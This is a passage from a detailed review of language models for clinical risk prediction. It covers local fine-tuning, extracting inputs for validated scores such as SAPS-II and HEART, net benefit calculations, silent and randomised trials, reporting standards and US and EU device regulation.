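| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

According to the abstract, local fine-tuning increased the AUROC by up to 11.74%. This is a relative increase, from 0.512 to 0.572 at the smallest hospital, and it could be due to chance because that test included perhaps 60 readmissions. Even after fine-tuning, the model was poor at ranking that hospital's patients by their risk of readmission.

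Calibration improved more clearly. At the smallest hospital, the shared model had an expected calibration error of 0.42, although only 14.4% of patients were readmitted. If the model had only underestimated risk, its error could not have exceeded 0.144, so most of its predicted risks must have been far too high. Training on local outcomes corrects this kind of error, but Rahman and colleagues did not test whether simple recalibration would have been enough.

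Local fine-tuning can also improve ranking when the same words or measurements mean different things in different places. For example, a note that a social worker has visited may be routine at one hospital, while at another it may suggest that the patient has nobody at home. Recalibration can't correct for this difference in meaning. The timing of tests causes a similar problem. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* found that common ways of using irregular test times improved results in the original setting, but the gains did not hold when the pattern of testing changed.

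Adding notes from similar patients at the other hospitals worked less well. Rahman and colleagues tried this for the two smallest hospitals. At the smallest, it raised the AUROC from 0.709 to 0.748 for patients from the training period, but lowered it from 0.512 to 0.500 for later patients. The added notes apparently did not reflect what had changed at that hospital.

*PULSE-ICU* (2025) gives a more encouraging example, although it models coded intensive-care events rather than language. Its developers trained it on MIMIC-IV and applied it unchanged to three other intensive-care datasets, where its average AUROC was about 0.65. A small amount of local fine-tuning improved it. On every dataset except eICU, the pretrained model fine-tuned on 30% of the local data did better than a network trained from scratch on all of it. This helps hospitals with few recorded outcomes, but the model's poor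 performance before fine-tuning shows that it was not ready to use elsewhere unchanged.

One of those collections, PhysioNet 2012, is only partly external, because its patients come from an earlier version of MIMIC and so from the same Boston hospital. *LLM4EHR* (2026), which combines a language model with intensive-care measurements, also used PhysioNet 2012 as its second dataset after pretraining on MIMIC-IV, and its developers fine-tuned it on PhysioNet patients before testing it. The result shows that the pretraining helps with patients from another period, but not whether the model would work in another hospital.

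Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a locally adapted model is different from the one its developers tested. AdaCVD, for instance, matched the Framingham score in the American cohort only after training on about 1,500 of the cohort's members, and that result applies to the adapted version. A hospital that adapts a model has to set aside some of its own patients for a new test, preferably the most recent ones. Small hospitals are likely to need adaptation most and to have the fewest patient outcomes available for it. A hospital with a few hundred outcomes may do better to recalibrate the model without changing its weights, or to fit a simple regression to the same patients.

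## Using a language model to fill in a validated score

A hospital with too few recorded outcomes to adapt a language model can keep the clinical score it already uses and have the model extract the score's inputs from the patient's record. An ordinary program, rather than the language model, then calculates the patient's risk from those inputs using the published formula.

Doctors usually enter a score's inputs by hand and don't always agree on them, as happened with the TIMI chest-pain score. *AgentMD*, an earlier project in which a language model ran clinical calculators, lists typing errors and subjective items among the causes of this variation.

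### SAPS-II, step by step

The first step is to choose a score that fits the patient and the question. SAPS-II suits the 72-year-old woman in intensive care because she is an adult medical patient and her doctors want to know her risk of dying in hospital. It would not suit a patient with burns, because its developers excluded such patients.

The language model then looks for each of the 17 inputs, with its unit and the time of measurement. SAPS-II uses the worst value from the first 24 hours, so if systolic pressure drops to 95 at hour six and to 65 at hour 30, the score uses 95. The model should also copy the passage that contains each value so a nurse or a program can check it against the record.

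Some inputs may be missing. Suppose nobody measured the woman's bilirubin, a blood test worth 0, 4 or 9 points. Her other findings add up to 37, so her total is between 37 and 46. The program uses the 1993 formula to calculate a risk of 19.6% for a total of 37 and 37.0% for a total of 46.

The doctor should receive this range, along with the inputs, their sources and the name of the missing test. Assuming the bilirubin is normal would produce a single figure of 19.6% and hide the uncertainty. If the hospital has refitted the formula to recent patients, the program should use that version.

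### Where the errors arise

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured extraction and calculation separately. The test had 1,100 questions about patient notes and covered 55 medical calculators, including calculators for risk scores, drug doses and due dates. GPT-5.5 wrote the code for each calculator once, and a fine-tuned Qwen model with 8 billion weights extracted the inputs from each note.

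The Qwen model got 97.5% of the inputs right, but only 86.7% of the final answers. A calculator needs about six inputs on average, so if errors were independent, about 14% of patients would have at least one wrong input. Extraction errors accounted for 80 of the 146 wrong answers. Without the calculators, the model answered 69.5% of the questions correctly.

One error involved HEART, a risk score for chest pain. A 47-year-old man had diabetes and high blood pressure and was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The Qwen model did not infer from the drug that he had high cholesterol, so it counted two risk factors instead of three and gave him a score of 4 instead of 5. Both scores mean moderate risk, so the error would not have changed his category.

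The other 66 wrong answers came from the calculator code or from its handling of units, dates and rounding. In one case, the code searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer name contains the shorter one, the code confused the two drugs, as it would every time, and gave an equivalent steroid dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. Zhong and colleagues had checked each calculator on only eight examples, so a hospital would do better to use thoroughly tested code.

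A language model can extract risk factors accurately but still misjudge the patient's risk if it also calculates the score. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, 11 models read 30 invented patient descriptions and applied SCORE2, a European cardiovascular risk score. The models identified the usual risk factors almost perfectly, but their final risk categories agreed only moderately with those chosen by three cardiologists. Ten of the 11 models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it.

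By contrast, *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis* reports that language models calculated EuroSCORE II, a score for the risk of dying after heart surgery, with a smaller average error than an algorithmic approach did. A correctly coded formula makes no arithmetic mistakes, so the algorithm's errors probably came from its inputs.

Invented descriptions and short case reports are also easier to read than a real patient's file. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* is an exception, because it used real clinical documents and compared the results with the scores doctors had recorded.

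### RiskAgent

A language model can also choose which score to use. *RiskAgent* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) connected a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights to 387 calculators from the medical website MDCalc. A search program first finds the five calculators whose descriptions best match the question. The Llama model picks one, extracts its inputs, runs it and uses the result to answer the question. It then reviews these steps and can repeat any that went wrong.

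The test used multiple-choice questions with four options. Half asked for a risk category, such as "high risk", and half asked for a number.

| Model | Category questions | Number questions |
|---|---|---|
| RiskAgent, 8 billion weights | 78.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4.5 | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| o1 | 56.3% | 58.8% |

RiskAgent was the only model in this table that could use the calculators. The others had to calculate each score from memory, so the large gap mostly reflects access to calculators. Giving calculators to other base models, including GPT-4o, raised their accuracy by 17 to 44 percentage points. All of these models are now old.

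GPT-4o chose input values for each calculator and wrote the 12,352 questions. The correct answer was whatever the calculator returned, so the test did not involve patients' outcomes, although the paper describes the task as risk prediction. RiskAgent could get a perfect score by using the calculators correctly, even if the risks they returned were badly out of date.

RiskAgent chose the right calculator for 93% to 98% of the questions, but it too had trouble with extraction and got the inputs right for only 68% to 71%. It did much worse on MedCalc-Bench, an outside test of medical calculations, where it answered 27.3% of the questions correctly. A version based on GPT-4o answered 67.7% correctly, compared with 46.1% for GPT-4o alone.

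RiskAgent's instructions require the language model to choose a value for every input from the calculator's options. If a note does not mention a finding and the calculator has no "unknown" option, the model has to guess or enter "no".

### When a note does not mention a finding

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested an alternative in which the language model marks each finding as present, absent or unknown. For every finding it calls present or absent, it has to quote the note, and a program changes the finding to unknown if the quotation does not match the text exactly. For a score that adds up points, the program then calculates

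lowest score = known points + fewest possible points for each unknown finding

highest score = known points + most possible points for each unknown finding

If every score in this range falls in the same risk category, the missing findings cannot change the patient's category. HEART, for example, treats 0 to 3 points as low risk and 4 to 6 as moderate. A patient with 2 known points and no result for troponin, a blood test worth up to 2 points, could have a total of 2, 3 or 4, so the program prompts for the result. It does not do so for a patient with 0 known points, who would be at low risk whatever the result.

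Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, tested using a language model to fill in six calculators for 1,200 invented emergency patients. Some of the calculators, such as HEART and the pneumonia score CURB-65, are prognostic, while others help with diagnosis or drug doses. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the findings, and a simulated doctor answered questions. One of the methods compared was an agent, in which Claude Opus 5.5 decided when to ask a question, run the calculator or answer.

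| Result | Ask about every missing finding | Ask only if it could change the category | Agent | Count missing findings as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Questions per patient | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Category too low | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Correct category, unreliable doctor | 87.0% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 88.0% |

Counting missing findings as normal put about one in 12 patients in too low a category. Asking only the questions that mattered was as accurate as asking all of them and took about half as many questions.

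In the last row, the simulated doctor sometimes gave a wrong answer or none. Treating missing findings as normal then had the highest accuracy, because refusing to choose a category counted as an error and this method rarely refused. When it chose a category, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with about 97% for the methods that asked questions. It still put 8.4% of patients in too low a category.

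These figures come from invented patients, whom Vera Zúñiga selected so that for half of them the category could not be determined from the note. The size of the error depends on that share. Claude models both wrote and read the notes, which may have made extraction easier.

The study also used 584 real case reports from MedCalc-Bench, without the questions. The documented findings were enough to determine the category in 52% of all reports, but in only 13% of the HEART reports. Counting missing findings as normal gave the same category as the benchmark in 69% of all reports and 22% of the HEART reports.

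The last two figures probably overstate the harm of counting missing findings as normal, because MedCalc-Bench's own answers follow the same rule. Vera Zúñiga's code reproduced all the HEART answers when it used the benchmark's inputs, so the mismatches must come from differences between what the language model and the benchmark's annotators found in the reports.

### A hybrid for childhood appendicitis

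A locally trained model can replace the published score. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* describes ClaMPAPP, in which Llama 3.1 extracts findings from a description of a child with abdominal pain and an XGBoost model uses them to estimate the chance of appendicitis. The task is diagnosis rather than prognosis, but the division of work is the same. The developers trained the XGBoost model on 580 children in Regensburg, Germany, and tested the whole system on 202 other children from Regensburg and 301 from Düsseldorf.

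| System | Regensburg: missed, of 86 with appendicitis | Regensburg: false alarms, of 116 without | Düsseldorf: missed, of 230 with appendicitis | Düsseldorf: false alarms, of 71 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |

ClaMPAPP missed far fewer cases of appendicitis than the same Llama model did alone, but in Düsseldorf it wrongly flagged 61% of the children without appendicitis. Using Llama's extracted findings instead of the original tables lowered the XGBoost model's accuracy slightly, from 89.5% to 85.1% in Regensburg and from 81.1% to 80.7% in Düsseldorf.

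ClaMPAPP's estimated risks were poorly calibrated in both cities. In Regensburg, the AUROC was 0.982, but the risks were too high. The calibration intercept was −2.936, so a child with a stated risk of 50% had only about a 5% chance of appendicitis. In Düsseldorf, the AUROC was 0.804 and the intercept was close to 0, but the risks were too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.513. A child with a stated risk of 90% had roughly a 74% chance of appendicitis, and a child with a stated risk of 10% had roughly a 23% chance.

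Using a conventional model to calculate the predicted risks therefore did not make them accurate. Recalibration improved them, but the developers fitted and tested each correction on the same patients. The two hospitals also need different corrections. Applying Regensburg's correction in Düsseldorf would make the predicted risks there far too low.

The test was also easier than real use. The developers had no doctors' notes, so they used Llama 3.1 to write descriptions from the tables. The inputs included length of stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives and which may reveal whether the child had surgery. ClaMPAPP also lost its advantage in Düsseldorf when the developers swapped the two halves of each description. Its accuracy there fell to 76.4%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 70.8% to 79.7%.

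### What the score's validation still covers

The best argument for using a language model to fill in an existing score is that doctors already know how the score performs, including where it fails. But this knowledge applies only if the model's inputs are measured the same way as in the studies that tested the score. Suppose nurses in those studies recorded blood pressure once an hour, and the language model searches a record with a reading every minute. The model will find lower minimum pressures, so some patients will get higher scores without being any sicker.

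A FRAX score taken from clinic notes could instead be lower than one based on the same patient's answers. A doctor filling in FRAX asks whether a parent broke a hip, but an ordinary note may not mention it, and FRAX counts a blank as "no".

The design also leaves out the rest of the record. If a note says that the woman in intensive care and her family have decided against further life support, her SAPS-II score is still 37. A language model that estimates the risk directly could use that note. ClaMPAPP's results cannot show how much accuracy a hospital loses by leaving out such information, because its descriptions contained only the variables in the tables.

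### Scores built by language models

Language models can also help construct new scores. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents AgentScore, which builds checklists of up to six rules worth one point each. GPT-5 proposes the rules from a description of the data and summary statistics, without access to individual patients' records. A program tests each rule on patient data and rejects those that predict poorly or largely repeat another rule.

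One checklist for predicting death among hospital patients with heart failure gives one point each for an emergency admission and a creatinine between 1.5 and 5.0, and it has four more rules about other blood results. Three or more points mean high risk. A doctor can use it without a computer, but the cut-offs can be odd. A creatinine of 6 gets no point, even though it indicates worse kidney function than a creatinine of 4, which gets one.

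Over eight prediction tasks, including death and long hospital stays, AgentScore had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.68 for FasterRisk, an existing method for building point scores. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues limited FasterRisk to weights of −1, 0 and 1, although it can normally use larger ones. The checks against patient data were essential, since GPT-5's checklists averaged only 0.59 without them.

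The paper also reports that AgentScore did better than established scores and guidelines in two external tests. In predicting deaths from cystic fibrosis within three years, an AgentScore checklist built on data from British patients had an AUROC of only 0.601 when tested on Canadian patients. In predicting deaths in intensive care, AgentScore had an AUROC of 0.738, but a rival method, Optimal Checklists, reached 0.759. The researchers describe the intensive-care dataset, PhysioNet 2012, as covering two hospitals, although its patients probably all came from Boston.

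AgentScore treats a rule as unmet when its input is missing, so a missing finding counts as normal. Randomly removing a quarter of the measurements from the intensive-care test lowered the AUROC from 0.738 to 0.688.

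## What must be shown before clinical use

A prediction helps a patient only if someone makes a better decision because of it. Suppose a model correctly gives the 72-year-old woman in intensive care a 40% risk of death. If her doctors are already doing everything they can, the prediction won't change her care. If they call a kidney specialist a day earlier because of it, it may save her life. But if they give up too soon because of it, she may die when she could have survived. The model's AUROC and calibration, measured before anyone used it, would be the same in all three cases. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems*, a review of intensive-care models, also warns that better prediction does not necessarily lead to better patient outcomes.

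### The decision threshold and net benefit

The decision threshold, *t*, is the risk at which acting and not acting are equally good. It depends on what the action does. Suppose treatment brings a benefit *B* to a patient who would otherwise have the outcome, and a harm *H* to a patient who would not. For a patient with risk *p*, treatment is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. The two sides are equal at the threshold, so

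*H* / *B* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A doctor who treats patients once their risk reaches 10% is willing to treat nine unnecessarily to help one. At a threshold of 50%, the doctor would accept only one unnecessary treatment for each useful one.

Net benefit uses this ratio to put useful and unnecessary treatments on the same scale:

net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t* / (1 − *t*)

TP (true positives) is the number of flagged patients who have the outcome, FP (false positives) is the number of flagged patients who do not, and *n* is the total number of patients. A model with a negative net benefit is worse than treating nobody, which has a net benefit of 0.

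The brain-haemorrhage study that compared four ChatGPT prompts, *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, did not report net benefit, but it can be calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities and the 86 deaths among the 435 test patients. The table assumes that doctors act on every patient with a stated risk of at least 50%, and that 50% is also the right threshold for the decision.

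| Whom doctors act on | Died | Survived | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patients flagged by XGBoost | 50 | 17 | 0.08 |
| Patients flagged by ChatGPT, zero-shot | 83 | 154 | −0.16 |
| Same, with examples | 85 | 216 | −0.30 |
| Same, with reasoning | 77 | 123 | −0.11 |
| Same, with examples and reasoning | 77 | 115 | −0.09 |
| Everyone | 86 | 349 | −0.60 |

For the zero-shot prompt, the calculation is 83/435 − 154/435 × 1, or −0.16. This is as bad as treating 16 of every 100 patients unnecessarily and helping nobody. ChatGPT's AUROC with this prompt was 0.874, which many researchers would call good, but a hospital would do better to ignore its percentages than to take them at face value.

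The ranking is still useful. Suppose the treatment is milder and the right threshold is 20%, so that an unnecessary treatment counts a quarter as much as a necessary one. Treating the same 237 patients that ChatGPT flagged would then have a net benefit of 0.10, compared with about 0 for treating everyone. But the hospital would have to know that ChatGPT's "50%" is a sensible cutoff when the true threshold is 20%, and it can learn this only from patients whose outcomes it knows.

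Underestimating risk also does harm. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* reports net benefit for a decision about early planning in the emergency department. The study covered 175 patients, 139 of whom died or had a disability when they left hospital. In the last two rows, the prompt also included the risk calculated by a conventional model.

| Strategy | Net benefit at a 50% threshold | Net benefit at an 80% threshold |
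|---|---|---|
| Act on everyone | 0.59 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1 with the conventional model's risk | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 with the conventional model's risk | 0.59 | 0.46 |

GPT-5 ranked patients about as well as GPT-4.1 (AUROC 0.85 against 0.84) but was less useful at both thresholds. At the 50% threshold, acting on every patient appeared better than following GPT-5's predictions, although the intervals overlap. Adding the conventional model's predicted risk to the prompt helped, but the researchers found no evidence that the combination was more useful than the conventional model alone.

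Net benefit is easy to calculate and should be in every study of a prognostic model, but it assumes that treatment would have helped every flagged patient who has the outcome. This can overstate the benefit, because some outcomes cannot be prevented and treatment may do least for the patients at highest risk.

### Silent trials

A silent trial runs a model on current patients in the setting where the hospital intends to use it, without letting the predictions affect care. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes this stage as neglected compared with building models and testing them formally in clinics. Silent trials expose problems that do not appear in a cleaned research dataset, such as unfinished notes and late laboratory results.

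Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, ran an early silent trial of NYUTron, the predecessor of Lang1. From January to April 2022, NYUTron processed each discharge note when the doctor signed it and predicted whether the patient would be readmitted within 30 days. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 were followed by readmission, and NYUTron correctly predicted 82% of these. Its AUROC was 0.787, close to the 0.799 it had reached on stored records from late 2021.

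The model flagged about 13,000 patients, or 45% of everyone discharged, and only 20.6% of those flagged were readmitted. Six doctors reviewed 100 of the readmissions it had correctly predicted and judged 27 preventable. If the same share applies to all the correctly predicted readmissions, only about one in 18 flagged patients had a preventable readmission. A hospital that gave every flagged patient a follow-up visit would then need about 18 visits to prevent one readmission, even if the visits averted every preventable case.

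NYUTron also predicted much higher risks for planned readmissions (82% on average) than for unplanned ones (32%). A planned readmission, such as for the next round of chemotherapy, is easy to predict and does not need to be prevented. Predicting either kind correctly raises the AUROC. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the final test had to be randomised trials of interventions based on the predictions.

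The model a hospital runs may also be a reduced version of the one in the research paper. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a conventional model that predicts deaths after surgery. The full version used 58 inputs and had an AUROC of 0.925, but the version built into the live record system used 32 inputs and had an AUROC of 0.874.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent silent trial, which added the language model Mixtral to an existing sepsis alarm. The alarm uses COMPOSER, a conventional model that calculates a sepsis risk score every hour from vital signs and laboratory results. In the new version, COMPOSER-LLM, a score above 0.75 still triggers an alarm. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, Mixtral searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and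 of conditions that resemble it. A separate program then calculates how likely each condition is, and the alarm sounds only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely and Mixtral has found a suspected bacterial infection.

The trial ran in "silent mode", according to Springer Nature Communities' *COMPOSER-LLM*, and covered 754 visits to two emergency departments in San Diego in May and June 2024. Both versions caught 70.8% of the sepsis cases, but precision rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. This implies that false alarms fell from roughly 290 to 70, while correct alarms stayed at about 98. At a threshold of 20%, the net benefit would rise from about 0.03 to 0.11.

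This is the most convincing prospective result for a language model in this field, but the model does not estimate the risk. It extracts findings for another program, and only for patients whose COMPOSER predictions are uncertain. When Shashikumar and colleagues used a language model to identify sepsis in stored records from the notes alone, it detected just 34% of cases.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials differ widely in their methods and measures of success, and that there are no clear guidelines for running them.

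### Do patients do better?

Very few studies have examined what happens when staff can see a language model's predictions. The San Diego hospitals switched from COMPOSER to COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. The conference abstract *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) compares the periods before and after the switch. Doctors answered "no infection suspected" to 25–30% of alerts before it and 18–22% after. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

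Fewer dismissed alerts are welcome, but the abstract has no results on deaths or other patient outcomes. Alerts also rose from about 127 to about 247 a month, which is strange for a change meant to remove false alarms, and the abstract gives no reason. Something else may have changed at the same time, and its effect would be hard to separate in a before-and-after comparison.

In a before-and-after study of 6,217 patients with sepsis, the introduction of the original COMPOSER, a conventional model rather than an LLM, was associated with a fall of 1.9 percentage points in hospital mortality, according to Physician's Weekly.

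Hospitals sometimes put a prediction into use before anyone has tested its effect. NYU Langone's *AI Tool Accurately Predicts Need for Posthospital Nursing Care* describes a language model that predicts which patients will go to a nursing facility instead of home. The best version was 88% accurate. Only 15% of the hospital's patients go to such a facility, so if the test patients had the same mix, predicting "home" for everyone would be about 85% accurate. Doctors can already see the predictions in the live record system. William Small, who helped develop the tool, hopes for a randomised trial in which doctors would see the predictions for some patients but not others.

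As of December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have shown that a language model's risk predictions improve patients' outcomes. The closest large trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested general advice instead of risk estimates. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the language-model group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the language model, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. It enrolled 9,691 patients in under three months, which suggests that large trials of this kind can be done quickly.

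Risk predictions from other kinds of AI have helped patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which a program estimated the risk of death from a heart tracing and warned the doctor when the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk tracings, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. The absolute effect was small, about one death prevented per 140 patients, so a new trial would need roughly 24,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

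Medical AI in general has the same shortage of evidence. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the US regulator had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 devices to registered trials, and only three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths, serious illness and readmissions. Their search could have missed unregistered studies, but even several times three would be a tiny share of the authorised devices.

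### How use changes the data

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, its apparent accuracy becomes hard to interpret. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of death under usual care, and a model predicts this correctly. Staff monitor them more closely, which halves the risk, and 20 die. The model now seems to have overstated the risk. If the hospital recalibrates it to match these results, the next 100 similar patients get a predicted risk of 20%, staff give them only usual care, and 40 die.

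The opposite error is more disturbing. Suppose a model gives 100 patients with a brain haemorrhage an 80% risk of death, although only 40 would die with full treatment. Doctors withdraw life support from 50 of them, who all die, and 20 of the 50 who get full treatment also die. The death rate is 70%, fairly close to the prediction, so the model would look nearly right in a routine calibration check, even though it had contributed to 30 deaths that full treatment would have prevented.

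Old records can contain this effect before any model is in use. The haemorrhage studies count deaths from any cause, which would include deaths after doctors withdrew treatment. If doctors tend to withdraw treatment from patients with unreactive pupils, a model trained on those records will overestimate how likely these patients are to die if treatment continues.

Recording treatment decisions, including decisions to stop treatment, helps researchers recognise both problems. A more reliable remedy is to keep hiding the predictions for a randomly chosen group of patients. Their outcomes show what happens without the model, so the hospital can measure calibration and benefit together. This is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the predictions help.

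### Reporting standards

Three documents set out what a study of such a model should contain. TRIPOD+AI, the guideline for reporting prediction models, recommends that researchers state who the patients were, when and how the outcome was measured, how they handled missing data and how they chose the sample size. They should also report the model's calibration and how well it ranks patients by risk, its results for different patient groups, and whether others can get the data and code.

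TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, adapts this to language models. Researchers following it should report the exact model version, its training cutoff date, the full prompts and the settings used to generate answers. The Japanese study of GPT-5 followed it and gives the version, the service and the week in August 2025 when the researchers ran the model. In the ChatGPT haemorrhage study, the researchers could not identify the exact version they had used, and they thought no single guideline fitted their comparison.

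PROBAST+AI, also from 2025, is for assessing finished studies. It has separate questions for how researchers built a model and how they tested it, covering the patients, inputs, outcome and analysis. A reviewer could, for example, use it to mark down a study for using discharge codes to predict death in hospital. Because the original PROBAST predates most medical AI, *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* left generative models out of its bias ratings.

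A study can be well reported even if its model is useless. These documents let readers find the faults, but none requires evidence that patients benefit.

### Rules in the United States and Europe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain programs that support doctors' decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance replaced the 2022 version on January 6, 2026. The next day, the FDA withdrew a separate document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

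One condition of the exemption is that the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). The new guidance is looser in other ways and no longer strictly rules out risk scores (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* summarises an example in which a program that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established facts such as blood pressure and smoking can be exempt, but is a regulated device if it uses unvalidated inputs or predicts an imminent event.

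Going by that example, software that fills in FRAX and displays every input has a fair chance of being exempt. A fine-tuned model that estimates the risk of death during an intensive-care stay probably does not, because the predicted event is near and a doctor cannot check how billions of weights produced the number. A written explanation might not solve this, as the LLMSurvival examples showed.

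Regulation does not guarantee that a device has been tested in a trial either. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the older product may itself have little clinical evidence.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, normally places software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. An independent body must assess such software before sale. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A model that guides decisions about life support could easily be in class III. Hospitals that build software for their own patients can avoid part of this process only if, among other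 conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets their needs.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. AI medical devices that need independent assessment count as high-risk. These duties had not started to apply by December 2026, so for now the medical device rules matter more.

Under both systems, whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker says it is for. A general chatbot sold for writing and research does not become a medical device just because a doctor asks it for a patient's risk of death, so no regulator has checked the answer.

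### The order of tests

Developers generally agree that tests should start where mistakes cannot hurt anyone. *Prediction of Hospital Associated Infections During Continuous Hospital Stays* (2025) proposes a silent run, then a pilot, then gradual expansion with continued checks on calibration. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) calls clinical use of its own model premature until researchers have tested it in patient subgroups, checked its calibration under changed conditions and studied how users respond to the evidence it displays. Neither plan includes a randomised trial. With that added, a reasonable order is:

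1. **Retrospective study.** Researchers check for leakage and repeatability, compare the model with a recalibrated score and a simple regression, and calculate net benefit at the threshold doctors would use.
2. **External validation.** They test the finished model, unchanged, at other hospitals and in the patient groups it is meant for.
3. **Silent trial.** The hospital runs the model on live records, recalibrates it if necessary and checks the corrected risks on newer patients.
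4. **Pilot.** A few staff see the predictions, and researchers record what they do differently and whether they rely on the model too much.
5. **Randomised trial.** Researchers compare patients' outcomes with and without the predictions, together with a stated action for high-risk patients.
6. **Gradual expansion and monitoring.** The hospital extends the model to more wards and keeps checking it.

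A language model may be out of date before a long trial ends. Repeating every step for each new version would be impractical, but a hospital can keep a fixed set of old records and run the old and new versions on it. If the new version moves many patients across the decision threshold, it needs at least another silent trial, and perhaps a new randomised one.

Monitoring also takes longer in small units. If a hospital has 1,000 patients a month with an average stated risk of death of 10%, it should expect 100 deaths, and the number will usually fall between about 81 and 119 if the predictions are accurate. A month with 130 deaths therefore calls for an investigation. A unit with 50 such patients a month should expect five deaths but could easily have anywhere from one to nine, so it may need a year or more of data to detect that its patients are dying 30% more often than predicted.
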